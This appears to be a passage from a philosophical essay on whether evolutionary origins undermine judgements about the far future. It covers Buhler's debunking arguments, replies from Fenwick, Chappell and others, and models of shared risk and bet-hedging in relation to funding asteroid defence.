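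Buhler can deal with all of these sources by replacing the selection premise with a wider one, that no process, whether selection, learning or culture, has corrected people's mistakes about what improves the far future. The wider premise is plausible because nobody has seen how the far future turns out. DiGiovanni's reply to Ngo about missing feedback relies on the same fact. But the argument would then depend very little on evolution, and could be made without mentioning natural selection.

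The other missing premise, which Buhler assumes, is that people are justified in their beliefs about a subject only if their judgement on it is better than chance. St. Jules notes that a supporter of phenomenal conservatism could deny this. On that view, a person has some justification for believing something simply because it seems true to them, and this might apply even to beliefs about a policy's far-future effects.

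Buhler agreed that he had assumed otherwise, and added a footnote that calls the extra premises uncontroversial. But phenomenal conservatism has serious defenders, so the premises are disputed. Those defenders generally accept that a person can lose the justification an appearance provides by acquiring a good reason to doubt it. A driver who learns that nobody has ever checked the fuel gauge against the tank has such a reason, even if the gauge might be accurate. On the widened selection premise, people's judgement calls about the far future have never been checked for accuracy either. Phenomenal conservatism therefore weakens the general argument but doesn't refute it.

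### The comparison with election forecasts

Another commenter found the selection premise solid but objected that reasonable disagreement does not make a question hopeless. Before the 2024 US presidential election, well-informed people disagreed about the fair price of a bet on the winner. Both sides had good reasons and relied partly on hunches they could not explain. Their disagreement did not mean they should all have settled on 50%.

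Buhler agrees that election forecasts involve judgement calls, but he thinks the selection premise is false about elections for at least some forecasters, because there is evidence that they do well. He presumes that people with a good sense of where their own society was heading survived better.

To provide evidence against the selection premise, someone would have to show that certain people's judgement calls about the far future beat chance. For elections, a researcher can collect many forecasts, wait for the results and count the successes, but the results of forecasts about the far future will not arrive in time. Many old long-range forecasts whose dates have passed are too vague to help much. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that in many cases nobody can determine whether such a forecast came true. A forecast that a policy will do more good than harm is even harder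 to check, because the researcher must judge how good the outcome was as well as establish what happened.

In a weaker test, researchers could ask people to choose between pairs of policies and then, fifty years later, ask judges with very different values which policy in each pair had turned out better. If some people reliably chose well, that would be evidence of skill, though the skill might not extend to the next million years.

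Buhler and the commenter ended by disagreeing about what to do with conflicting estimates. Suppose the commenter thinks there is a 53% chance that teaching altruists about longtermism does more good than harm, and Alice, who is equally well informed, thinks it is 45%. Buhler says he has no more reason to trust either figure than one picked by a chimpanzee throwing darts. The commenter replied that both people could still act on their own figures, and could even strike a bargain. This is correct if they are entitled to precise figures, but Buhler disputes that they are. He recommends suspending judgement, which a person can express as an imprecise credence, rather than settling on 50%.

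The commenter also doubted that judgement calls form a distinct class, because support for beliefs varies from very strong to almost none, with no clear point where evidence stops and intuition begins. If so, the general argument supports losing confidence gradually as the evidence gets thinner, and being agnostic only when there is almost none. There is probably almost no evidence about the long-run value of humanity's survival, but there is more about whether a particular telescope will find asteroids.

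### The selective argument

Many people have no opinion about what would be good for the far future, but Buhler observes that most of those with an opinion think reducing existential risk is good. He asks why they believe this rather than the opposite, and why they don't stay agnostic. Their judgement calls might come from selection for pro-natalist beliefs, which favour having children and increasing the population, so he asks optimistic longtermists to defend the claim that these judgements have a reliable source.

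A belief can be true whatever its origin. Someone who learns Pythagoras's theorem from a habitual liar can still check the proof. Buhler thinks origins matter for beliefs about existential risk because there is no such proof to check. The arguments for and against reducing the risk are inconclusive, so a judgement call settles the matter. He cites the philosopher Guy Kahane, who holds that the origin of a belief matters most for its justification "when reasons have run out". Chappell denies that origins matter this much even then.

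If the argument works, it supports agnosticism, not the view that extinction would be good. Buhler explains that a reason to think a belief unwarranted is not a reason to believe its opposite. He singled out optimistic longtermism only because it is more popular than pessimistic longtermism.

Suppose that 90% of people would feel that preventing extinction is good if the far future were going to be good, and that the same percentage would feel this if it were going to be bad, because selection gave them the feeling either way. By Bayes' rule, learning that someone has this feeling multiplies the odds that preventing extinction is good by the ratio of the two percentages, which is 1. A person who began with a range of 30% to 70% for the probability that preventing extinction is good should therefore keep that range.

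If only 60% would have the feeling when the future was going to be bad, the ratio is 1.5, and the range rises to about 39% to 78%. The feeling would be evidence for pessimism only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that people were less likely to have the feeling when it was correct than when it was wrong. Selection for wanting children could make the feeling uninformative, but it gives no reason to expect a ratio below 1.

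### Fenwick's objections

Cody Fenwick replied to the post by noting that people reason themselves into and out of pro-natalist views, often with the help of mathematics. Buhler answered that mathematics alone cannot settle the question, and that the fact that people can reason their way out of a belief shows only that the selection pressure towards it was not overwhelming. Buhler is right, because people can also reason themselves out of a fear of spiders, and this tells us little about where the fear came from.

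Fenwick's more serious objection is that a plausible story about selection is not a finding of evolutionary psychology. Buhler replied that the claim that selection favoured pro-natalist beliefs was easy to defend, because people who were optimistic about humanity's long-term future had more children than others, other things being equal. He considered it trivially true that selection had some such effect, and thought the issue was how strong it was compared with any selection for correct beliefs.

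Fenwick pointed out that Buhler had not shown that the optimism is heritable. This may sound like a technicality, but selection changes nothing without it, as the breeder's equation from genetics shows:

*R* = *h*²*S*

Here *S* is the difference between a trait's average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and its average in the whole population. Heritability, *h*², is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genes whose effects add together. *R* is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

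Suppose psychologists could measure optimism about humanity's future on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average parent scored 5 points above the average person. With a heritability of 0.2, the next generation would score 1 point higher than the current one. With a heritability of zero, it would score no higher, however many children the optimists had. Buhler gives a reason to expect parents to be more optimistic than average (a positive *S*), but no reason to expect optimism to be heritable (a positive *h*²). Optimistic parents might also teach their children their outlook, but to argue that, he would need evidence about upbringing.

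Fenwick also argued that such stories are just as easy to tell about other views. Pessimism about the future could have been useful because it alerts people to danger. Pessimistic longtermism could have spread because it led people to care about their own families instead of distant generations. Agnosticism could have spread because thinking about the far future takes effort and had no practical use. Fenwick did not believe any of these stories, but used them to show that a person can claim "some evolutionary pressure" towards almost any belief.

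Buhler objected that pessimistic longtermists do care about distant generations, but think it would be better if those generations did not exist. Optimists want to save humanity and enlarge the population, while pessimists want the reverse, and he doubted that the two attitudes are equally good for survival and reproduction. Fenwick replied that the effect of a belief depends on a person's other beliefs and opportunities. For example, optimistic longtermists might be so busy preventing extinction that they have fewer children than pessimists.

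Buhler is right that selection would favour optimism over pessimism, since wanting there to be fewer people would probably discourage at least some pessimists from having children. But he set agnosticism aside for simplicity, and it is a more important rival to optimism than pessimism is. For most of human history, nobody could affect whether the species survived, so a person who never thought about the subject would have lost nothing and saved some effort. If selection affected such views at all, it most likely produced indifference.

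Some evidence also points away from pro-natalism. Fenwick observed that many people find it intuitive that creating a happy person is morally neutral, which would be surprising if selection had strongly favoured the opposite view. Buhler considered these people irrelevant because most of them are not longtermists, and he wanted to explain what longtermists believe. But Fenwick is right to count them, because longtermists are a small and recent group with no evolutionary history of their own, so any inherited tendency that explains their views should also appear in other people. Surveys about extinction and future people therefore test Buhler's hypothesis.

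### The standard of proof

Fenwick would accept a debunking argument against a belief only if evolutionary psychologists had established that selection is the best direct explanation for the belief. The explanation must be direct because evolution plays some part in every human belief. Fenwick quoted an answer from ChatGPT on how researchers establish such explanations. According to this answer, they look for a trait that solved a problem in the ancestral environment, occurs across cultures, develops reliably in childhood and closely suits its task. They also compare humans with other species, measure heritability and estimate the trait's effect on reproduction.

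The criteria are sensible, though a chatbot's answer has little authority. They distinguish optimistic longtermism from the belief that people have special obligations to their families, which is Fenwick's example of a belief more open to debunking. Biologists have studied favouritism towards kin in many species, and every human ancestor had to divide food and attention between relatives and others. Buhler offers no comparable evidence about optimistic longtermism. No ancestor had to choose between policies that would affect the species in a million years, so it isn't clear what problem the belief would have solved.

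Fenwick's standard is probably too strict, because evidence can weaken a belief before it establishes the best explanation for it. If there were a one in three chance that selection alone had produced an intuition, a careful person would rely on it less. The standard should also apply to both sides, and optimistic longtermists have no findings from evolutionary psychology to show that their judgement calls have a reliable source. But beyond a possible selection pressure, Buhler needs at least evidence of a heritable disposition and evidence that it affects what people believe about the far future.

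The best way to meet this lower standard starts from another of Fenwick's objections, that selection more plausibly favoured people who tended to have sex and wanted to care for their children than people with particular intuitions about population ethics. Buhler can accept this, because love of children and fear of death may spill over into judgements about humanity, so that people who cannot bear the thought of losing their own family also recoil from human extinction. In his last message, Buhler asked whether the disagreement came down to whether selection had to favour concern for the long-term future itself. Fenwick did not answer, but on the spillover account selection only had to favour an ordinary heritable trait that clearly matters for reproduction.

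This account needs less luck than the idea that good judgement about the far future is a by-product, because a feeling can spread to a new subject whether or not it is right about it. The account still needs evidence. If concern for one's own children drives the belief that extinction would be bad, then people who have just been thinking about their children should hold that belief more strongly. And if people care about human extinction only because they are attached to their own kind, they should care almost as much when an equally happy species would take humanity's place. Buhler reports no tests of this sort.

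### What remains of the two arguments

Buhler called both posts preliminary and said he was considering an academic paper on the selective argument, but no such paper seems to have appeared. *On Cluelessness*, his series of five forum posts as of December 2025, includes both arguments but expands neither, and its longest post is about unawareness. In more recent comments, Buhler still holds that people should be deeply uncertain whether their actions help or harm the far future, though he grants that there are plausible arguments on the other side. He makes this case without mentioning evolution.

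Buhler's original selective argument fails because nobody has shown that selection favoured optimistic beliefs about humanity's long-term future. The spillover account is a reasonable hypothesis that might justify a small loss of confidence. The general argument is stronger once its selection premise covers every process that could correct mistakes. It then gives the funder a good reason to doubt any firm judgement, favourable or unfavourable, about the long-run value of humanity's survival.

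The general argument also casts doubt on some judgements that Buhler wants to keep. He thinks there are good reasons to reduce animal suffering in the near future, and would set aside the long-run effects of doing so. But selection did not obviously favour correct beliefs about the moral importance of animals, and nobody has discovered by trial and error how much a hen's pain matters. Buhler could reply that reducing severe pain is good on almost any plausible view, so no delicate weighing is needed. That reply would work in the clearest cases, but not for a choice between helping a thousand hens and helping one child, which depends on a judgement that nobody has been able to check.

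## The case that origins do not settle the matter

The cases for trust and distrust both rest on using an intuition's evolutionary history as evidence about whether to believe it. Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, finds the same split in the general debate about evolution and morality, where some philosophers think evolution vindicates moral beliefs and others think it undermines them. Richard Yetter Chappell thinks it does neither. In his view, people should judge a moral belief by how plausible it is given everything else they believe, and its causes are not in themselves evidence for or against it.

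Chappell developed this view in reply to an argument about morality as a whole. Philosophers were discussing that argument years before Buhler applied a version of it to the far future.

### Street's dilemma

Realists about value believe that some truths about what is good, or what people have reason to do, hold regardless of what anyone thinks or feels about them. If realists are right, torture would still be bad in a world where everyone admired it. Street (2006) argues in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that realists cannot explain how natural selection could have produced creatures who know such truths.

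Street starts from values shared across very different cultures. Almost everyone thinks they have a reason to stay alive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that a favour deserves one in return. Creatures with the opposite values, who sought out predators and attacked their young, would soon have died out. She thinks our ancestors inherited simple tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, as a chimpanzee might feel when something threatens its infant, rather than complete moral judgements. In her view, these tendencies strongly influenced the judgements people later put into words. The spillover account of optimistic longtermism has the same structure, so Fenwick's objection about heritability is less of a problem for either, although Street admits that the evolutionary details are speculative.

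Realists then have to say whether selection had anything to do with moral truth. If it didn't, forming values under its influence is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would arrive only by luck. A realist could reply that people have done some of the steering by reflecting on their values for thousands of years. Street answers that people can criticise one value only by relying on others, and selection influenced those too.

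Alternatively, realists can claim that selection favoured people who recognised moral truths because recognising them helped people survive and reproduce. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks it is worse than the simpler hypothesis that moral tendencies spread because the behaviour they caused helped people reproduce. For example, parents who felt they ought to feed their children left more descendants because they fed them, and adding that the feeling was correct doesn't improve the explanation. The simpler hypothesis also explains tendencies that many people now reject, such as treating outsiders worse than members of one's own group, which would have directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A realist who thinks this tendency is mistaken can't explain it as the recognition of a moral truth.

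Street concludes that realism is false and that what is valuable depends in the end on what people value, but not that people know nothing about value. Richard Joyce gives a similar argument in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006) but thinks that moral claims purport to describe something independent of people's attitudes. According to Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Joyce reasons that people have no grounds for their moral beliefs because biologists can explain why people have them without assuming that any are true. Joyce suggests that people might still keep morality as a useful fiction.

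### Debunking some beliefs or all of them

Kahane shows that debunking arguments share a simple form with two premises:

1. A certain process explains why a person holds a belief (the causal premise).
2. That process does not track the truth (the epistemic premise).

If a person would have formed a belief whether or not it was true, the belief is unjustified, at least once the person learns where it came from. For example, someone who tosses a coin to decide what to believe has no reason to expect the belief to be true. A mother who would admire her son whatever he did is in a similar position when she judges his behaviour.

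The causal premise is harder to establish than it looks, because a critic must show that nothing that tracks the truth also shaped the belief. Kahane mentions a suggestion that Karl Marx's theory of alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the disease drew Marx to the subject, he may later have found good reasons for the theory, and a critic would have to answer them. A belief's origin matters more when the belief rests on intuition alone.

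Kahane asks less of a debunker than Fenwick does in one respect. He thinks the debunker need not identify the correct evolutionary explanation if some such explanation is probably true and none of the candidates would track moral truth. An intuition that spread through chance changes in gene frequency would be even more like a coin toss than one that selection favoured. But the debunker still has to show that an innate disposition pushes people towards the belief.

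Street applies the argument to all beliefs about value, and Joyce applies it to all moral beliefs. Others apply it only to some moral intuitions. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push someone in front of it to save the five. The psychologist Joshua Greene suggests that people evolved a strong aversion to close-up violence because it has always been possible, whereas killing someone by redirecting a vehicle is too recent to provoke the same response. The philosopher Peter Singer adds that it makes no moral difference how long ago a method of killing became available. Both use this selective argument to defend utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most well-being overall.

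Singer would prefer to build ethics on self-evident axioms instead of intuitions about particular cases. Lillehammer (2011) points out in *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions* that philosophers have traditionally called grasping such axioms "intuition" too. Singer therefore still depends on intuitions, though fewer of them.

Kahane worries that evolutionary arguments against some moral intuitions will undermine others too. Greene asks whether people can justify neglecting children far away if they feel little for them only because their ancestors could never have met such children. Kahane replies that evolution equally explains why people care about children nearby, so an egoist could use the same argument to conclude that nobody needs to help any child. Utilitarians might say that reason has extended people's concern from their own circle to everyone. Kahane compares this to persuading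 a man who obsessively counts the blades of grass in his backyard that his own lawn is nothing special. If counting grass is pointless, counting all the grass in the world is just as pointless.

Utilitarians also rely on the belief that pain is bad, which has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and impartiality*, makes this point against Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek, who use evolution to argue against giving special weight to oneself and one's family. He says their argument either fails or also undermines the belief that suffering is bad.

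Buhler's selective argument has the same problem. If a spillover from the fear of death discredits the belief that extinction would be bad, then the evolved aversion to pain should discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Pessimistic longtermists rely on that belief, and so does Buhler when he recommends reducing animal suffering in the near future. Kahane allows that selection may explain some beliefs more fully than others, in which case people should lower their confidence in proportion. But he expects this adjustment to affect many of their most basic values.

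### Why Chappell thinks the causes are irrelevant

Derek Parfit, a realist, tried to answer the debunking argument by denying that evolution had produced most of people's basic beliefs about value. He conceded that if it had, this would count strongly against those beliefs. Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, considers this concession a mistake. If evolution did not cause those beliefs, some other natural process did, such as upbringing or culture. On Parfit's own view, moral truths have no causal powers, so they could not have influenced upbringing or culture either. Every basic moral belief therefore has causes that moral truth did not influence, and a rule that rejects all beliefs with such causes leaves no moral beliefs.

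Chappell also argues that nobody can judge whether a process leads to true moral beliefs without assuming something about which moral beliefs are true. In a similar example from Parfit, a despot demands proof that a clock is right but forbids any assumption about the time. Nobody could provide that proof, even if the clock were right. Chappell imagines meeting an alien species. People would conclude that evolution had given the aliens fairly good moral judgement if they were kind to one another and to other creatures, and poor judgement if they enjoyed torture. Either conclusion would rely on human moral beliefs, and Chappell thinks people may assess their own species in the same way. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, also defends realism by starting from a particular claim about value, arguing that realists can accept one half of Street's dilemma if the claim is true and the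 other half if it is false.

In later work, Street compares a realist who trusts human values to someone who insists, without evidence, on having won the lottery. There are countless consistent sets of values, including some on which pain is good, so the chance that evolution happened to give humans the correct set seems tiny. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because of how the draw works, but no draw decided whether pain is bad. Street would need something like the principle of indifference, applied to all possible moralities, and he sees no reason to think pain is as likely to be good as bad.

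People may still be lucky to have the values they do. In Chappell's *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), lightning strikes a swamp and by chance produces an exact copy of the mathematician Leonhard Euler. The copy is lucky to have such a good brain, but its proofs are as sound as Euler's. Similarly, Chappell thinks a person with good moral judgement has justified moral beliefs, however that judgement arose and whether or not the person can convince a sceptic of it.

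An optimist and a pessimist about the far future can both say this of themselves. It explains how one of them could be justified but doesn't help them find out which. They also lack the kind of check that other mathematicians could run on the proofs from the swamp.

Koon (2024), in *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking*, replies on behalf of debunkers that people should not rely on an ability to show that the same ability is reliable. Someone who learns that a drug has impaired their mathematical reasoning may use what they know about drugs to decide how worried to be, but not their own calculations. In Koon's view, a realist who cites moral intuitions to show that moral intuitions are reliable resembles an astrologer who consults the stars to find out whether horoscopes work. The realist cannot even make the modest assumption that well-being is good, because people may accept it only as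 a result of the same intuitions.

Several philosophers object that this reasoning undermines itself, since it relies on people's sense of what counts as a good reason, which selection also shaped. Koon thinks this objection would prove too much, because it would mean that a person could never lose confidence in their moral beliefs, even on learning that something had damaged their whole capacity to reason about what they ought to do or believe.

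Koon's rule is sensible when the doubt is limited, as with the drug, because the person has plenty of other beliefs to rely on. If the doubt covers every belief about value, the person has none left to rely on, and Chappell is right that nobody could meet the standard. The widened version of Buhler's general argument, that nothing has ever corrected people's mistakes about what improves the far future, looks like a limited doubt, but trial and error has never corrected people's beliefs about whether pain is bad either. Anyone who wants to reject judgements about the far future and keep the judgement that pain is bad has to explain the difference between them.

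### The hypnotist

Parfit and Chappell disagree most directly about an example in the third volume of Parfit's *On What Matters*. A hypnotist tosses a coin to decide whether to make people believe that sex between siblings is wrong or that it is not wrong, and they end up believing that it is wrong. Parfit says that people who discovered this could not justifiably assume that their belief was true.

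Chappell agrees that they can't simply assume it, but thinks this was just as true before they heard about the hypnotist. He thinks they should look for reasons. Perhaps such relationships tend to have bad consequences, in which case the belief is justified, or perhaps no good reason supports it. The coin toss makes no difference to either conclusion. He accuses Parfit of the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its source instead of its merits.

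Knowing where an intuition came from can help people decide what to check, even though it doesn't settle whether the intuition is right. Lillehammer describes experiments in which people still condemned incest after hearing that the case involved no risk of pregnancy or family trauma. If the aversion evolved because inbreeding harms children, then its origin suggests a possible reason for the belief and also shows when that reason doesn't apply. Lillehammer therefore recommends keeping the intuitions that would fit an ethical outlook informed by the best evidence about their causes.

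Brandon, a reader of Chappell's post, raised a harder problem. Chappell tells people to test the suspect belief against their other moral beliefs, but a process just as indifferent to truth may have produced those too. Chappell answered that people can assess a few beliefs at a time against the rest, without doubting them all at once. He added that a system of beliefs can be reliable whatever its source, like the mind of the Euler in the swamp.

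This works well for beliefs that have many connections with others, but less well for judgements about how much one thing matters compared with another. Suppose the hypnotist had rolled dice to decide how many hours of mild headache are as bad as one hour of agony, and a woman left the session feeling strongly that the answer was 50. When she learns about the dice, she should stop relying on that number, because the feeling was her only reason for it and she would have felt as sure of any other. She can still believe that agony is worse than a headache, even if she learns that the hypnotist implanted that belief too.

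Many of the judgement calls that decide whether humanity's survival is good overall resemble the number 50. They concern how much weight to give wild animals, extreme suffering or people who might never exist, and small changes in these weights can reverse the answer.

### When arguments run out

In 2025 Chappell applied his view to the far future in comments on Buhler's *Optimistic Longtermism and Suspicious Judgment Calls*. Buhler asked him to imagine a woman who favours population growth entirely because that belief helped her ancestors reproduce. Buhler said that she could only be right by luck, and that learning this should discredit her belief. Chappell repeated that philosophical truths never cause anyone to believe them, so the same complaint applies to every philosophical belief, including Buhler's own standard for when to trust one. He also argued that if pro-natalism is broadly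 correct, selection for pro-natalist beliefs is not an unreliable source of belief, just as evolution disposed people to believe, correctly, that pain is bad.

Chappell considers it plain good judgement that it would be bad if everyone died. He allows that something could overturn this belief, but thinks it should take much more than a debunking argument. In an earlier post, *It's Not Wise to be Clueless*, he compared such doubts with radical scepticism. Nobody can prove, for example, that the universe did not spring into existence five minutes ago complete with fossils and memories, yet people should be confident that it didn't, even if they can't say why. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* draws the same parallel, and warns that people would have almost no beliefs left if they gave up every conclusion they could not prove to a sceptic. Elsewhere, Chappell adds that when some people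 doubt a claim and others believe it, the question may be difficult rather than hopeless.

Buhler protested that he had only told people to ask whether their judgement calls are reliable, not to abandon them. He also objected to the phrase "everyone died", because it appeals to ordinary feelings about death that have little to do with the long run. Another commenter argued that longtermists consider extinction exceptionally bad because there would be no future people. Early death can't be the reason, the commenter said, because if small animals are sentient, most of the world's individuals may already die prematurely every few weeks. Chappell replied that he had meant to include the absence of future people.

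Buhler and the commenter are right that the wording matters. Almost nobody doubts that it would be bad if eight billion people died tomorrow, but it's much less obvious that it would be bad if no more people came into existence. The long-run value of reducing extinction risk depends mainly on the second claim, and Chappell's confidence in the first doesn't automatically justify confidence in the second.

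Buhler thought that if he and Chappell had discussed every consideration and still weighed them differently, all they would have left to discuss is whether either person's judgement calls correlate with the truth. Kahane says that origins matter most in this situation. Chappell answered that they would probably have nothing left to discuss, because each would rate the other's reliability by his own view of the truth.

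Buhler asked whether it would then be arbitrary to prefer his own judgement to Chappell's. Chappell said it would not, because a person can have a good reason that others fail to recognise. Each can keep his own starting point, though perhaps only one of them is entitled to, and luck partly determines which. This answer is coherent but gives the funder little help, because a pessimist who opposes the asteroid system could give the same answer with the same confidence.

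Under phenomenal conservatism, the way things seem to the optimist and the pessimist could give each of them some initial justification. Chappell's theory is stricter, because it counts only people whose basic judgement is in fact sound. But phenomenal conservatism still allows for debunking. Michael Huemer, a leading defender of the view, writes that evolution "may have endowed us with biases that affect our moral judgements", and that sociobiology can help people to correct them (quoted in Kahane).

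### Intuitions that predict and intuitions that express a norm

In *When do intuitions need to be reliable?*, DiGiovanni offers a way to keep the doubt from reaching every moral belief by separating two uses of intuition. One is as a predictor, meaning evidence about the world or about what people themselves would think after more reflection. A chess grandmaster's feeling that White is winning is good evidence because the grandmaster has had mistakes corrected over thousands of games, while a beginner's feeling is poor evidence. Intuitions about physics are a poor guide to subatomic particles because people formed them by dealing with medium-sized objects.

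People sometimes use an intuition to express how compelling they find a norm. Many feel, for instance, that a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living can't be better than a smaller population of very happy people. DiGiovanni thinks that their lack of experience with vast populations is no reason to distrust this feeling, because they aren't forecasting anything. Others may reject the norm, but they need a reason other than the intuition's unreliability.

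People who say they wouldn't push someone in front of the trolley could mean two different things. They might mean that their reluctance is a sign of some deeper moral difference between pushing someone and diverting the trolley, which they have yet to identify. DiGiovanni thinks Greene's and Singer's arguments plausibly discredit this claim. Or they might find it compelling in itself that one should not push. Evidence about the reliability of intuitions doesn't count against this second view, though DiGiovanni has little sympathy for a norm without any deeper justification.

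DiGiovanni notes that the division is less clear for realists. If moral truths exist independently of anyone's attitudes, then finding a norm compelling amounts to predicting that it is one of those truths, and Street's challenge applies again. Realists can answer with Chappell that no basic belief about value could meet the demand for a suitable cause. But this reply does not defend predictions about the world. Good weather forecasters succeed because evidence connects their beliefs to the weather, and it is fair to ask for a similar connection when someone forecasts how humanity will treat animals on other planets.

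DiGiovanni made a related objection in the exchange with Chappell. He argued that a verdict on an action's total effect on everyone's welfare across the cosmos is an extraordinary claim that needs strong support, unlike the basic moral belief that pain is bad, and that an intuition about the final answer doesn't provide that support. Chappell replied that high standards do not automatically favour suspending judgement, because refusing to make a good judgement is also a mistake. This is true, but anyone who uses it to defend a particular verdict first has to show that the verdict is a good judgement.

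### Three claims about preventing extinction

The funder considering the asteroid system needs to distinguish three claims: that extinction would be bad, that the system lowers the risk of extinction, and that it makes the future better.

The claim that extinction would be bad can express a norm that holds whatever would have happened later. A funder may think it terrible for everyone to be killed, or wrong to let humanity's projects and traditions end, without having to show that this intuition has a good forecasting record. But if the claim means that the world would contain less total value without humanity, it also depends on predictions about how future people and animals would live.

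The claim that the system lowers the risk of extinction is purely a prediction. No moral intuition, however compelling, supports it, and Chappell's defence of basic moral beliefs does not apply to it. To assess it, the funder should ask how many large asteroids astronomers have found and whether engineers have deflected a small one.

The claim "The system makes the future better" combines predictions with norms. Suppose every future life is either happy or miserable, and one happy life exactly offsets one miserable life. If 60% of lives will be happy, the average value of a life is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and survival is good. If only 45% will be happy, the average is 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.1, and survival is bad. Someone who chooses 60% over 45% because it feels right is using intuition to predict, and nobody has ever had a chance to correct that intuition. Now suppose two people agree on 60%, but one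 thinks a miserable life counts twice as much as a happy one. That person's average is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. Their disagreement is about a norm, so a forecasting record could not settle it.

In a discussion of *Rule high stakes in not out*, one participant suggests a way around the missing predictions. Some plausible views imply that what is good by ordinary standards also tends to be good in the long run, and hardly any imply the reverse, so even slight confidence in those views might be enough to favour the asteroid system. Another participant objects that this fails if the expected effects are imprecise. The argument also needs evidence for its prediction that ordinary goodness and long-run goodness go together, and finding it obvious that everyone's death would be terrible does not provide that evidence.

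## Whether natural selection favours long-run survival

The survival argument assumes that selection favoured people who gave something up to avoid ruin. Whether it did depends on whether ruin strikes a whole type at once or each member separately. Type C from the earlier comparison leaves three offspring per member, but the whole type has a 1% chance of dying out in each generation, so it almost certainly disappears within 500 generations. Suppose instead that each member faces the 1% risk separately, so that one parent's bad luck has no effect on the others.

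Selection favours the gamble in this case. Once type C has many members, about 1% of them fail in each generation, and the type grows by a factor of 2.97. After 20 generations it has almost 3 billion members, compared with 1 million for the cautious type A. Even a lineage with a single founder has only about a 1% chance of dying out. Nearly all of that risk comes in the first generation, because the chance that the founder's three offspring all fail is one in a million.

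### Shared and independent risks

A risk can strike all carriers of a trait together (a shared risk) or each carrier separately (an independent risk). In *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, the economist Arthur Robson (1996) showed that in a randomly changing environment, selection favours individuals who are less averse to independent risks than to shared ones. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare independent risk to individuals tossing their own coins, and shared risk to one giant coin that decides for everyone. Only shared risk holds a large population's growth below the ordinary average, as with type B.

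Selection can even favour a type whose members each have worse prospects. Suppose good and bad generations are equally likely, and type B's members all average 4 offspring in a good generation and 0.5 in a bad one. The type then grows in the long run by a factor of 1.41 per generation. If those averages fell to 3.9 and 0.4, but a separate coin toss decided whether each member had a good or bad outcome, a large population of the type would grow by a factor of about 2.15 per generation.

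The result depends partly on how a model treats time. According to Robson and Robalino, the penalty for shared risk disappears in a model where births and deaths happen continuously and don't depend on age. If shared conditions switch a population's growth rate between 1% and 3% a year, and each lasts half the time, the population grows as fast in the long run as it would at a steady 2%. The penalty generally returns once fertility or mortality varies with age, as both do in humans. *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* also distinguishes gradual changes in conditions from natural disasters that cut a population at once. The survival argument is mainly about such disasters.

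Robson and Robalino describe an experiment that tested whether people have the predicted attitude. Each participant stacked between 0 and 50 boxes, and a laser then fired at a random height. The participant earned money for every box if the laser missed the stack, and nothing if it hit. Someone indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes. Participants who faced the laser alone stacked 19.5 on average.

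Participants stacked fewer when their choice also applied to 30 other people who faced the same laser. They might have been reluctant to gamble with other people's money, so in another version everyone chose only for themselves but still shared one laser. They were again more cautious than when they were alone. In a third version, the participant's stack hung from the ceiling, so they tended to win when the others lost, and the extra caution disappeared. The effect was about as large as the difference in risk-taking between men and women. These results fit Robson's prediction, though participants could also have learned to dislike shared losses during their lives.

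The economist Robin Hanson suggested in *Evolved Preferences* (1997) that Robson's result might explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war, plague or ecological collapse. This pattern is weak evidence for his explanation, since people may also fear wars and plagues more because they are less familiar or get more attention in the news.

People can be averse to shared risk without caring about others. In one of the models that Robson and Robalino review, selection favours individuals who try to have as many offspring as possible relative to everyone else. A surviving child is worth most to them when other people's children have died, so they dislike shared risks and would rather face a disaster that strikes their rivals but spares them. They would sooner protect themselves from a disaster than help to prevent it for everyone.

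### Seeds that wait for another year

*Optimal germination timing in unpredictable environments* defines bet-hedging as a strategy that makes reproductive success less variable but lowers its average. Biologists have studied it most closely in plants. In the classic example, some of an annual plant's seeds stay dormant in the soil even when conditions are good enough for them to sprout. *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development* traces the theory to the 1960s, when researchers predicted that this dormancy would increase long-run population growth where the weather varies unpredictably.

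Suppose each seed that sprouts produces ten new seeds in a normal year and none in a drought. Droughts come at random in one year out of five, and 80% of dormant seeds survive any given year. If all of a plant's seeds sprout, its line has the highest average growth, a factor of 8 a year, but the first drought wipes it out. If a fifth of the seeds stay dormant, the average falls to a factor of about 6.6 a year, but the line survives and grows in the long run by a factor of about 3.7 a year.

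*Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* reports that researchers have clearly demonstrated bet-hedging through delayed germination in these desert plants. The value of delaying germination also depends on how many seeds die underground, so selection favours only as much delay as is useful in local conditions.

These plants are good evidence for the third step of the survival argument, that selection favours accepting short-term losses to avoid ruin. That step depends on two conditions, which these plants meet. Droughts are common enough to test each line of plants many times, and the dormant seeds protect only the line that produced them, not neighbours whose seeds have all sprouted.

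### Dangers to the whole species

Many precautions against catastrophe protect everyone, including people who did nothing to help. Suppose that half of a population are preparers, who have 1% fewer offspring in each generation because they spend resources on preventing a disaster that would kill everybody. The other half spend nothing. After 100 generations without the disaster, preparers make up about 27% of the population, and after 500 generations less than 1%. The preparers make the whole population safer, but their share of it never grows, because the disaster kills both types if it comes.

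This limits the best argument for thinking that intuitions contain information about rare dangers. A disaster that strikes once in 25,000 years could have made a protective disposition common, but only if the disposition saved the people who had it and not others. A disposition to store food in a private cellar could spread this way, but a disposition to support deflecting asteroids could not, because deflection also saves the people who opposed paying for it.

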